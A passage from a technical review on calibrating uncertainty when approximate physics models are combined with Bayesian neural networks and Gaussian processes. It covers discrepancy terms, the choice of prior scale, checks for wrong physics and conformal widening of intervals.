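| Depth of cut | Data-only coverage at 90% | Hybrid coverage at 90% | Wider intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 mm | 100% | 89% | not reported |
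| 0.3 to 1 mm | about 88% | about 58% | hybrid |
| Over 1 mm | about 67% | about 67% | hybrid |

At medium depths, the hybrid's intervals were wider than the data-only ones but missed far more often. At large depths, they were also wider, but their coverage was no higher. The overall and per-depth coverage figures imply only about 25 medium cuts, so the hybrid's 58% coverage there has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That error is too small to explain a 30-point drop on the same cuts.

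Grewe and Frochte also report 67% coverage at the 90% level for a small network with dropout. The network's coverage figures are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests they come from the study's separate 15-cut test set. Fifteen cuts are enough to indicate that the network is overconfident, but not to rank it below the hybrid.

### How a wider interval can miss more often

An interval covers the true value only if it is wide enough for its centre's error. Suppose the centre is off by a constant amount $b$, plus random scatter with standard deviation $s$. An interval that extends a distance $h$ either side then has a coverage of

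$$\Phi\!\Big(\frac{h-b}{s}\Big)-\Phi\!\Big(\frac{-h-b}{s}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The table uses invented values on the scale of the milling data, with $s = 0.3$ mm.

| Interval (mm) | Constant error of centre (mm) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.49 | 0 | 90% |
| ±0.60 | 0 | 95% |
| ±0.60 | 0.54 | 58% |
| ±0.92 | 0.54 | 90% |

Widening the interval by about a fifth would normally raise coverage to 95%. If the physics also moves the centre by 0.54 mm, the widened interval's coverage drops to 58%, and restoring 90% takes an interval nearly twice as wide as the original. The intervals in the water-tunnel test were instead too wide, covering almost everything even though the physics was approximate.

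Grewe and Frochte conclude that the milling formula shifted the intervals, and note that the hybrid's variance includes uncertainty about the remainder but not about the formula. Adding a variance for the formula would widen the intervals but not recentre them. In principle, the Gaussian process for the remainder already allows for the formula's errors, much as the gap process does in SIM-FSVGD. The failure of the remainder process suggests that its assumptions about the size and smoothness of those errors were wrong, at least for medium cuts.

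Neither model in this comparison is a BNN, but the predictions of a BNN trained on the same remainders would also drift back towards the formula where data are sparse. Poor sampling or a crude variational approximation cannot explain the low coverage here, because the Gaussian process calculates its posterior exactly for a given covariance function. A BNN could add either problem to the shift. The exact percentages do not carry over to a BNN, which makes different assumptions about how the remainder varies.

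### Conditions outside the formula's range

Braun and colleagues warn that tightly constrained predictions may have "dangerously miscalibrated" uncertainty where the physics becomes inaccurate. The physics can become inaccurate when a machine begins to wear out in a different way, when processes that the model omits begin to interact, or when conditions leave the model's valid range. The network's intervals may stay narrow there because the physics rules out the behaviour that occurs.

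Researchers can also miss this danger if they fit the physics model to the test data. Braun and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fitted the parameters of two fatigue laws to the complete dataset before dividing it into training and test cases. The physics model therefore contained information about the test cases, which makes its predictions look more accurate than they would be on a new machine.

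The favourable heat-flux result does not address their warning. Furlong and colleagues removed every measurement outside the range where both formulas are valid, then chose the test cases at random from the rest. Their BNN was better calibrated with physics, but they tested it only under conditions for which the formulas were designed.

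## How can the trust placed in the physics be set, checked and corrected?

An approximate physics model makes a network overconfident when the prior assumes the wrong size or shape for the model's error. Engineers rarely know that error in advance, so they have to estimate it, check the estimate, and adjust the network's prediction intervals if necessary. Statisticians were working on these problems well before physics-informed networks existed.

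### Physics plus discrepancy plus noise

The standard framework comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. It writes each measurement as a sum of three parts:

$$y_i = g(x_i,\phi) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $g$ is the physics model with unknown parameters $\phi$, $\delta$ is the discrepancy and $\varepsilon_i$ is the reading error. The discrepancy has a Gaussian-process prior, and Bayes' rule updates $\phi$ and $\delta$ together. Kennedy and O'Hagan carried the remaining uncertainty about $\phi$ into the predictions, whereas modellers had typically fitted $\phi$ by ad hoc methods and treated the fitted values as exact. Their method also corrected the predictions for model errors that the data revealed. One of their examples used data from a radiation release at Tomsk.

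The gap process in SIM-FSVGD is a discrepancy of this kind. A remainder model is the special case in which $\phi$ is fixed. Learning $\phi$ and $\delta$ together is harder, because changing one can have the same effect as changing the other.

### Why parameters and discrepancy get confused

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The physics model says that work is $\beta x$, with a true efficiency $\beta$ of 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and delivers $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of $\beta$ from a fit that ignores the discrepancy, with their posterior standard deviations:

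| Readings | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data reduce the fit's uncertainty around a wrong value. With 91 readings between 2 and 6, the estimate is 17 standard deviations below the true value.

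Adding a discrepancy removes the false certainty but does not identify $\beta$, because every value of $\beta$ has a discrepancy that makes the total exactly right:

| Effort | Work done | Discrepancy if β = 0.65 | Discrepancy if β = 0.565 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | −0.12 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 2.17 | −0.43 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 3.00 | −0.90 | −0.39 |

A Gaussian process with mean zero makes small discrepancies more probable. The wrong efficiency requires a smaller discrepancy than the true efficiency does, so the prior pulls the estimate towards it. In O'Hagan's results, the posterior for $\beta$ became much wider and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed 0.65. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) cites a proof by Tuo and Wu that this approach's estimate depends on the discrepancy's prior, and that more data do not reduce the dependence.

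The confusion does little harm to predictions within the range of the data. With readings up to an effort of 4, predictions that included a discrepancy term were accurate at an effort of 1.5 and improved with more readings. At an effort of 6, more readings did not help. There the prediction relies on the physics model with its fitted parameters, which may be wrong.

Better prior knowledge of the discrepancy does help. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan required it to be zero with zero slope at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, because friction matters little at first and then takes a growing share of the work. They recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions of this sort. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) confirms that the informative prior performs well, but notes that such conditions on the slope are hard to obtain in practice. Myhill, Martinez and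 Russcher (2026), in *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models*, instead use a prior that pulls the parameters towards their best available estimates, and constraints that stop the discrepancy from having the same effect as a change in the parameters.

### A physics-informed prior with a discrepancy

Spitieris and Steinsland (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors*, build both parts into one Gaussian process. Their main example relates blood pressure $P$ to the flow of blood from the heart $Q$:

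$$Q(t) = \frac{P(t)}{R} + C\,\frac{dP}{dt},$$

where $R$ is the resistance of the vessels and $C$ measures how easily they stretch. The derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so a prior on pressure with covariance $K(t,t')$ determines the prior on flow. The covariance between the two is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[P(t),Q(t')\big] = \frac{K(t,t')}{R} + C\,\frac{\partial K(t,t')}{\partial t'}.$$

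Readings of pressure and flow can inform estimates of $R$ and $C$ without anyone solving the equation. To allow for errors in the physics, Spitieris and Steinsland add a second Gaussian process, called the discrepancy, to the pressure.

In a test on simulated data from a more detailed model with a second resistance, the fit without the discrepancy term gave a narrow posterior for $C$ with the true value in its tail. It also treated the error from the missing physics as noise, which made the intervals for pressure wide. Adding the discrepancy term improved both the parameter estimates and the predictions. The posteriors for $R$ and $C$ widened to include the true values, and the intervals for pressure narrowed.

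Measurements from one person over three heartbeats gave the same pattern. Without the discrepancy term, the model treated up to 60% of the measured flow as noise, which is implausible for such a regular signal. The study shows that the discrepancy term corrects the physics model, but it has no baseline without physics to show whether including the physics helped. It also reports no coverage percentages.

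### Learning the discrepancy from many systems

A single system may never provide enough data to separate its physical parameters from the model's discrepancy, but models of similar systems often miss the same physics. In a test with ten simulated individuals, *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) found that sharing information about the discrepancy reduced the uncertainty in the physical parameters by 54% to 70%.

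Venkataramanan, Vemuri and Denzler (2026), in *APIC*, extend this idea with an amortised method. They train a network once on many related systems, and it can then calibrate a new one almost immediately. The network is a neural process rather than a BNN, with one branch that estimates the physical parameters and another that estimates the discrepancy. Training starts with simulator runs whose parameters are known, then adds observations of the real systems and a penalty on large discrepancies.

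The first test resembles the pendulum. The physics model was a frictionless spring with a frequency between 3 and 8, but the real springs lost energy. Each method received 30 readings from a new spring.

| Method | Error in motion | Calibration error | Error in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.017 | 0.413 | 2.96 |
| Spitieris and Steinsland | 0.033 | 0.206 | 1.40 |
| Learned correction to the equation | 0.094 | 0.471 | 0.65 |
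| APIC | 0.015 | 0.128 | 0.08 |

The top row is a clear case of confusion between parameters and discrepancy. The predicted motion was almost as accurate as APIC's, but the average error in frequency was larger than the 1.25 that a constant estimate of 5.5 would give. The comparison favours APIC because this version of the Kennedy–O'Hagan method uses a single best value for each parameter, which omits part of the uncertainty.

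In the other two tests, one on predators and prey and one on a substance carried by a flow, APIC's calibration errors were 0.251 and 0.064, compared with 0.290 and 0.136 for the best baseline. One baseline scored 0.896, but calibration error averaged over evenly spaced levels cannot exceed about 0.5, so the scores are safer to use as rankings than as exact measurements. The readings came from random times within the test window, so these results concern interpolation.

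APIC's advantage comes from its large training set. The spring results used 128,000 examples, and with 8,000 the frequency error was 1.26, no better than the constant guess. The method suits a manufacturer that can run many simulations and has records from many similar machines, but it is of little use to someone with data from only one pendulum.

### Ways to set the prior scale

Most modellers have to choose the discrepancy scale for a single system. Suppose a pendulum model's errors at well-separated times are independent, with a true standard deviation of 0.4 degrees, and each reading has noise of the same size. The modeller wants to find the right prior scale $t$, which is 0.4 degrees.

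**Expert judgement** needs no data, only an engineer's estimate of how many degrees the physics could be off. With an estimate of 0.2, the 90% intervals far from any reading cover only 59% of true values, and with 0.8 they cover 99.9%, so guessing too high is the safer mistake. An expert can also describe how the error grows. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, which is teaching material, uses a discrepancy whose standard deviation is proportional to a power of the input. For the height of the frictionless pendulum's swing, no constant scale could fit both the error of about 5 degrees at the first turning point and the error of about 16 degrees after 15 seconds, whereas an allowance of 1 degree per second gives 3 degrees and 15 degrees at those times.

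**The marginal likelihood** is the probability of the data under a given scale, averaged over all the functions that the prior allows. In this example it is

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{N}\big(y_i;\,g_i,\,t^2+s^2\big),$$

where $s$ is the noise, and the scale that maximises it satisfies

$$\hat t^{\,2} = \max\Big(0,\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-g_i)^2 - s^2\Big).$$

With four readings, there is a 26% chance that $\hat t$ is exactly zero, in which case the model treats the physics as perfect. With 20 readings, the chance falls to 3%. For a BNN, variational inference gives only a lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

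**A further prior on the scale** avoids this collapse by averaging over plausible values of $t$. Spitieris and Steinsland use a broad half-Gaussian, the positive half of a bell curve. Suppose four readings differ from the physics by exactly as much as noise alone would produce. Maximising the marginal likelihood then sets $t$ to zero, whereas a half-Gaussian prior of width 0.4 gives a stated standard deviation of 0.30 away from the readings. Averaging takes more computation, and the result depends on the chosen width while data are few. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a guide to assessing discrepancies, warns that in an example with 11 observations the estimates will probably be imprecise unless the prior information is precise and reliable. Averaging also does not remove every problem, as *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) notes that Gaussian-process discrepancy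 models tend to understate the uncertainty about scale parameters.

**Held-out data** let the modeller choose the scale that gives the best NLL on readings kept out of training. This works for any network, but it needs many readings. In the example, it takes about 170 independent held-out readings for the average advantage of the correct scale over half that scale to reach two standard errors, and about 28 even if the readings are noise-free. The marginal likelihood has a similar limit, but it can use every reading both to train the network and to choose the scale. Held-out readings that lie between the training readings show only which scale is best for interpolation.

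With fewer than about 20 readings, an expert's range expressed as a prior on the scale is therefore the most defensible choice.

### Does tuning the prior use the data twice?

A prior is supposed to describe what the modeller knew before seeing the data, so choosing its scale from the data seems to use the same evidence twice. Whether this is a problem depends on the method.

With a prior on the scale, it is not. Bayes' rule updates the scale and the function together,

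$$p(f,t\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid f)\,p(f\mid t)\,p(t),$$

and the data appear once. Maximising the marginal likelihood does reuse the data, because it chooses $\hat t$ from them and then treats it as known. What is lost is the uncertainty about $t$, which matters with four readings and hardly at all with hundreds. Choosing the scale on held-out data is also legitimate, but the winning score is then too optimistic, so the final test needs fresh data.

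Reusing the data to centre the prior does much more harm. Suppose a modeller centres a prior on the average of four readings, sets its variance to that of the average, 0.25, and then updates it with the same four readings. This counts each reading twice, as if there were eight, so the stated variance halves although the actual error is unchanged. The 95% interval then covers the truth only 83% of the time.

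### Comparing readings with the prior

The simplest check for wrong physics asks whether the readings look like data that the prior could have produced. If the prior treats errors at different times as independent, the modeller can calculate

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-g_i)^2}{t_i^2+s^2}$$

and compare it with its distribution under the prior. For five readings, $S$ averages 5 and exceeds 11.1 only 5% of the time, so 11.1 is a natural threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate.

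The frictionless pendulum overestimates the first five turning points by 5, 9, 12, 14 and 16 degrees. With reading noise of 1 degree and a constant prior scale of 1 degree, $S$ is 351 and the prior clearly fails. With a prior scale that grows by 1 degree per second, $S$ is 8.9 and the prior passes. However, all five errors have the same sign, so a good prior would also treat them as correlated. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) gives a related rule for fitted models, which is to add a discrepancy term when the remaining errors form a smooth or correlated pattern.

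With five readings, the check has only moderate power. If the physics errors are typically twice as large as the prior implies and noise is negligible, it detects the mismatch 74% of the time. It can detect a prior that is much too wide only if the modeller also looks for unusually small values of $S$.

### Which coefficient did the network learn?

A network can also contain a different equation from the one in its documentation, perhaps because someone mixed up units or used an old configuration file. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* proposes an audit that recovers the coefficient from the trained network alone, without measurements or retraining. For the pendulum, the audit would look for the value of $\omega_0^2$ that brings the network's curve $f$ closest to satisfying $f''+\omega_0^2\sin f=0$. Least squares gives

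$$\hat\omega_0^2 = -\frac{\sum_k f''(t_k)\,\sin f(t_k)}{\sum_k \sin^2 f(t_k)}.$$

To judge whether a difference from the documented value is meaningful, the audit divides the points into 64 regions, resamples the regions 400 times and recalculates the coefficient each time. It raises an alarm if the difference is more than 2.576 times the resulting standard error.

On Burgers' equation, the audit raised 3 false alarms for 300 correctly specified networks. After ordinary training, it flagged all 30 networks whose coefficient was wrong by 2% or more, and 9 of 12 whose coefficient was wrong by 1%. Further training did not improve detection. The audit then flagged 8 of 12 networks with a 1% error and missed one with a 2% error.

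In a problem where the coefficient also shaped the network's architecture, the audit missed errors of up to 2% when the same wrong value appeared in both the architecture and the equation. When only the equation was wrong, the audit recovered about 45% of the error. The audit also cannot show that an equation describes the real system. A network trained on the frictionless pendulum equation would pass if $\omega_0$ were correct, because the missing friction is not a wrong coefficient. The study did not test Bayesian networks, but the audit could check the first step of Menicali and colleagues' method, which fits a network to an equation before using any data.

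### Varying the measurements

Ordinary cross-validation is a poor way to check an equation against measurements. Fock points out that every fold comes from the same measurement design and therefore leads to the same pseudo-true value, so a wrong equation can fit all of them equally well. His diagnostic, which he tested on the heated rod described earlier, is designed to answer three separate questions.

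A residual test checks whether the fitted equation explains the data. If it does, the errors should be no larger where the prediction is sensitive to the coefficient than elsewhere. A window test checks whether the fitted coefficient drifts between time windows by more than noise would explain.

| Test | False alarms, correct equation | Detections, wrong equations |
|---|---|---|
| Residual test, direct fit | 1 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
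| Residual test, trained network | 2 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Window test, direct fit | 11 of 200 | 60 of 60 |

The remaining question is whether the measurements could have revealed the problem at all. For this, Fock names a richer equation and calculates

$$T = \Big(\frac{\text{extra coefficient}}{\text{its standard error under this design}}\Big)^2.$$

If $T$ is below 1, the design cannot distinguish the coefficient from zero. In one test, the finest of three heat waves was made a hundred times weaker, and only that wave was given a different diffusion rate. The residual test flagged 2 of 30 datasets, the same as with a correct equation. But $T$ was 0.22, so the low number of flags was not evidence that the equation was correct. The remedy in that case is to change the experiment rather than the equation.

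The tests have other weaknesses. When the noise rose from 7% to about 14% of the signal, the residual test's detection rate fell from 100% to 30%. For one size of missing reaction term, it flagged only 2 of 30 datasets, while the window test flagged all 30. Strongly correlated noise raised the residual test's false alarms to 11 of 30, which Fock reduced by resampling the noise in blocks.

Incomplete training can also look like wrong physics. For one network with the correct equation, the residual test gave 30 false alarms in 200 runs, compared with 4 when the coefficients were fitted directly, without the network's free curves. Repeating a suspicious result with a direct fit can therefore distinguish a training failure from a wrong equation. All of these rates come from tests on one equation, and none of the tests used a BNN.

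### Widening the intervals with fresh data

When a modeller cannot repair the physics or the prior, conformal adjustment can still correct the average coverage. It treats the network as a black box and rescales its intervals using cases that played no part in training or tuning:

1. Set aside $n$ calibration cases and predict each one.
2. Calculate a score for each case, $|y_i-\mu_i|/s_i$, which is the error in units of the stated standard deviation.
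3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $(n+1)\times0.9$, rounded up, for 90% intervals. Call it $q$.
4. For a new case, report the interval $\mu \pm q\,s$.

Suppose nine pendulums, each measured once, give scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 2.1, 2.6 and 3.4. The network's own 90% intervals extend 1.645 standard deviations either side of the prediction and cover only six of the nine measurements. Since $(9+1)\times0.9=9$, the method replaces 1.645 with the ninth score, 3.4. For a prediction of 12 degrees with a stated standard deviation of 1 degree, the interval widens from 10.4–13.6 degrees to 8.6–15.4 degrees.

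The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten cases is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has at most a one-in-ten chance of being the largest. Coverage is therefore at least 90% on average, even if the physics is wrong or the BNN's posterior is poor. With fewer than nine calibration cases, no finite interval can have this guarantee.

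The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give more or less. With nine cases and continuous scores, there is a 13% chance that the intervals will cover less than 80% of future cases. With 99 cases, coverage usually stays within about 3 percentage points of 90%. Coverage is also averaged over all kinds of cases, so high coverage on easy cases can offset low coverage on hard ones. The method changes only the width of the intervals, so it cannot correct a shift in their centre like the one in the milling test.

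The guarantee fails when new conditions differ from those of the calibration cases, because the old scores are a poor guide to the new errors. In the simple machine with $\beta=0.565$ and noise-free readings, the physics model is off by at most 0.09 at efforts up to 4, so intervals of constant width calibrated there extend at most 0.09 either side. At an effort of 6 the error is 0.39, and the interval misses the true value. Adding thousands of calibration cases at efforts below 4 would not help.

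Byun, Yoon and Chang (2026), in *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration*, combine conformal adjustment with the Kennedy–O'Hagan approach. They add many artificial discrepancies to simulator runs and train a network to infer the parameters from the results. They then choose the smallest set of parameter values whose prediction bands reach the required average coverage on a synthetic calibration sample. This saves scarce measurements, but the coverage guarantee holds only if the real system is exchangeable with the synthetic ones. The modeller therefore has to choose artificial discrepancies that resemble the real one, which takes the same knowledge as choosing a good prior.
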